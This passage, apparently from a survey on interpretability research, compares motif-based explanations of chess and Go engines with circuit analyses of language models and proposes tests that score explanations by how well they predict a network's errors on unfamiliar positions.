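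The chess scores are still low. No model's average reaches 35%, which is what a rule that tossed a coin for each position would average. The coin's average is below 50% because the score is the lowest of three accuracies. The comparison is a little unfair to real motifs, which tend to give the same answer on a whole group of similar boards and so often score either very well or zero. A coin-tossing rule would score 87.5% or more only about once in 23,000 tries, but direct prompting alone produced at least two motifs at that level. One of them required an advanced White bishop that attacks a square next to Black's king. The share of motifs with high scores would therefore be more informative than the average.

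Checking motifs against the eight example boards is essential to BinProp, but it also isn't clear which of its other parts help. Qwen's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6% when Press and Golubev skipped that check and chose motifs only by how well they separate winning from losing positions in general. But picking at random among the motifs that passed the check worked about as well as using BinProp's ranking. In shorter runs, three of the four strongest models did better when they proposed motifs independently, with no feedback.

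### Do better scores mean better explanations?

Press and Golubev asked 15 titled chess players to compare explanations from the two methods without telling them which was which. In 232 answers, the players preferred BinProp's explanation 59.9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. On questions where all the players agreed, the figure was 74.6%, with an even wider interval. Keeping only unanimous answers exaggerates any preference, so some increase is expected. For example, if each answer independently favoured BinProp 60% of the time, pairs of players who agreed would favour it 69% of the time.

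The researchers also tested whether the motifs help to choose moves. They drew sets of ten motifs and weighted each motif, much as Shannon's formula weights pieces, so that the total predicted Stockfish's evaluation. They then counted how often this total was higher for the line that began with Stockfish's best move than for a weaker line. The motifs' held-out scores had a correlation of 0.66 with this frequency. Stockfish's evaluations determine what counts as correct in both measures, so the two aren't independent, but the result suggests that motifs with some chess content tend to get higher scores.

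### Explaining the move or explaining the network

Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well motifs separate good positions from bad ones, not whether the motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning. BinProp never examines an engine's activations. Its motifs explain why a move is good chess, so another strong engine that prefers the same move for different internal reasons could receive the same explanation. The lessons grandmasters took from AlphaZero have a similar limit, because the test was whether people could find good moves.

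The difference matters most when the engine is wrong. In the Go experiments, KataGo's evaluations determined which positions counted as winning. If KataGo rates a doomed loop as safe, the position enters the winning set, and a motif that returns True on it counts as correct. The motif might even reproduce KataGo's mistake without the test revealing it.

Press and Golubev also tried Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, a method developed by other researchers that does use a network's internals. It uses probes for 21 concepts in Leela's network to choose what a written comment should discuss. With Fable 5 writing the comments, it scored 5.1%, compared with 29.6% for BinProp. The probes could still be accurate despite the low score, because a probe can correctly detect a centralised knight that has little to do with why the position is good. Translating the comments into programs may also have lost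 some of their content.

### Reproducing the mistakes

An explanation of a network has to account for its bad moves as well as its good ones. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how often explanations of language models do this. They studied circuits, which are small sets of components that supposedly perform a task. To test a circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it, for example with average values, and compared its answers with the full network's:

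A_ok = P(circuit's answer = network's answer | network is right)

A_err = P(circuit's answer = network's answer | network is wrong).

In one task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence that mentions two people, one of them twice, and has to name the other as the recipient of an object. Four circuits, one built by hand and three found automatically, gave the same answer as the network on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the prompts the network got wrong, the circuits gave the correct name, so they solved the task better than the network they were meant to explain.

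The researchers then restored some of the components that the hand-built circuit had left out. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random extensions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Much of the missing influence came from the object in the sentence, which should be irrelevant. When the researchers replaced the information about the object with information for the word "snack", the circuit gave the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases where it had newly reproduced an error.

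Error agreement would also be useful for chess. The explanation that Leela plays whatever its look-ahead finds could match Leela's moves on nearly all the puzzles it solves. But the explanation's error agreement would be zero on the forgotten puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* whose solutions look-ahead had found, because it would predict the solution and Leela played a different move.

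### What interventions have to establish

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out four tests for the claim that a set of components produces a behaviour:

- Necessity: removing the components should damage the behaviour more than removing the same number of random ones.
- Sufficiency: the behaviour should largely survive when only these components work normally.
- Interchange: swapping their activations between two inputs should change the output accordingly.
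- Specificity: the intervention should affect this behaviour and leave others mostly intact.

A checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) adds that the result should hold on new data and across random seeds. Hu and colleagues warn that even a clear effect does not establish what a component does. When researchers switch off an attention head, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating in advance which other quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

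An explanation that passes these tests on familiar inputs may still fail on unfamiliar ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or met neither condition, so a network could classify every string correctly by counting or by checking the nesting. The string ")(" distinguishes the two rules because the numbers are equal but the nesting is wrong.

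The researchers looked for attention heads that marked the places in familiar strings where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. But one common type of head seemed to work against the rule. Networks with that type followed the rule more often when the researchers made all attention uniform. The heads were a good sign of which rule a network had learned, but they did not carry out that rule.

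Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). If game-playing networks behave similarly, a component that seems unimportant in ordinary games could determine the move in an unfamiliar position. Some one-layer networks judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. An explanation based on familiar strings would have missed this shortcut, because it gives many wrong answers on those strings and the networks could not have been using it there.

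Li and colleagues want explanations to come with something like the tolerances that engineers specify for an instrument, including the conditions where it may fail. Researchers explaining a chess network would need to state whether their explanation covers Chess960, endgames or only tactical puzzles. The method Li and colleagues use needs many networks that differ in how they generalise. Researchers could train hundreds of small Othello networks for this, but not hundreds of networks like KataGo.

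### A test with positions chosen by someone else

A full test would combine an explanation of a network's internals with Press and Golubev's held-out positions. One team would study the network, state which positions its explanation covers, and publish a fixed procedure that estimates how likely the network is to err on each position. A second team would choose the positions, including pairs of similar positions where the explanation predicts that the network will succeed on one and fail on the other. An exact solver, or a much deeper search, would determine which of the network's moves were mistakes.

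The teams could score the forecasts with

(1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the forecast probability of an error on position i, and oᵢ is 1 if the network errs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose the network errs on 10% of the positions. Someone who knows only this and always forecasts 10% scores 0.09. If an account identifies a fifth of the positions that contain all the errors, and forecasts 50% there and 0% elsewhere, it scores 0.05. It should also beat forecasts from simple clues such as the length of the winning line or the network's own confidence, because otherwise the study of the internals has added nothing.

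No published study of a game-playing network seems to have done all of this. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that understanding a model's internals may let researchers predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data, but says that detecting failures of generalisation is a significant challenge for current methods.

The nearest success is in language models. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used tasks for which earlier work had located activations that hold intermediate results. One task was to determine whether a price lies between two bounds. The researchers copied these activations from a new question into questions the model had already answered correctly. If the answers changed as the known algorithm predicts, they forecast that the model would get the new question right.

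The researchers measured how often this method ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. When they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the method scored 86%, compared with 63% for the model's own confidence. It was the best method in eight of ten altered settings. But the researchers chose the alterations themselves, and the method has to run the model on each question, so it can flag a likely error but can't predict one before the model runs.

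In chess, Balogh and Jelasity came close to the adversarial half of such a test with the opponent that steered games towards errors in the encoded board. Against each of the 12 networks trained on random games, this opponent forced an illegal move less often than random play did. Against the one trained on 10 million games with ordinary next-move prediction, it succeeded 54.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for random play. Their opponent that looked only at output probabilities nearly always succeeded against this network, which shows that there were many failures to find. This account of the network's internals was therefore a worse guide to those failures than random play.
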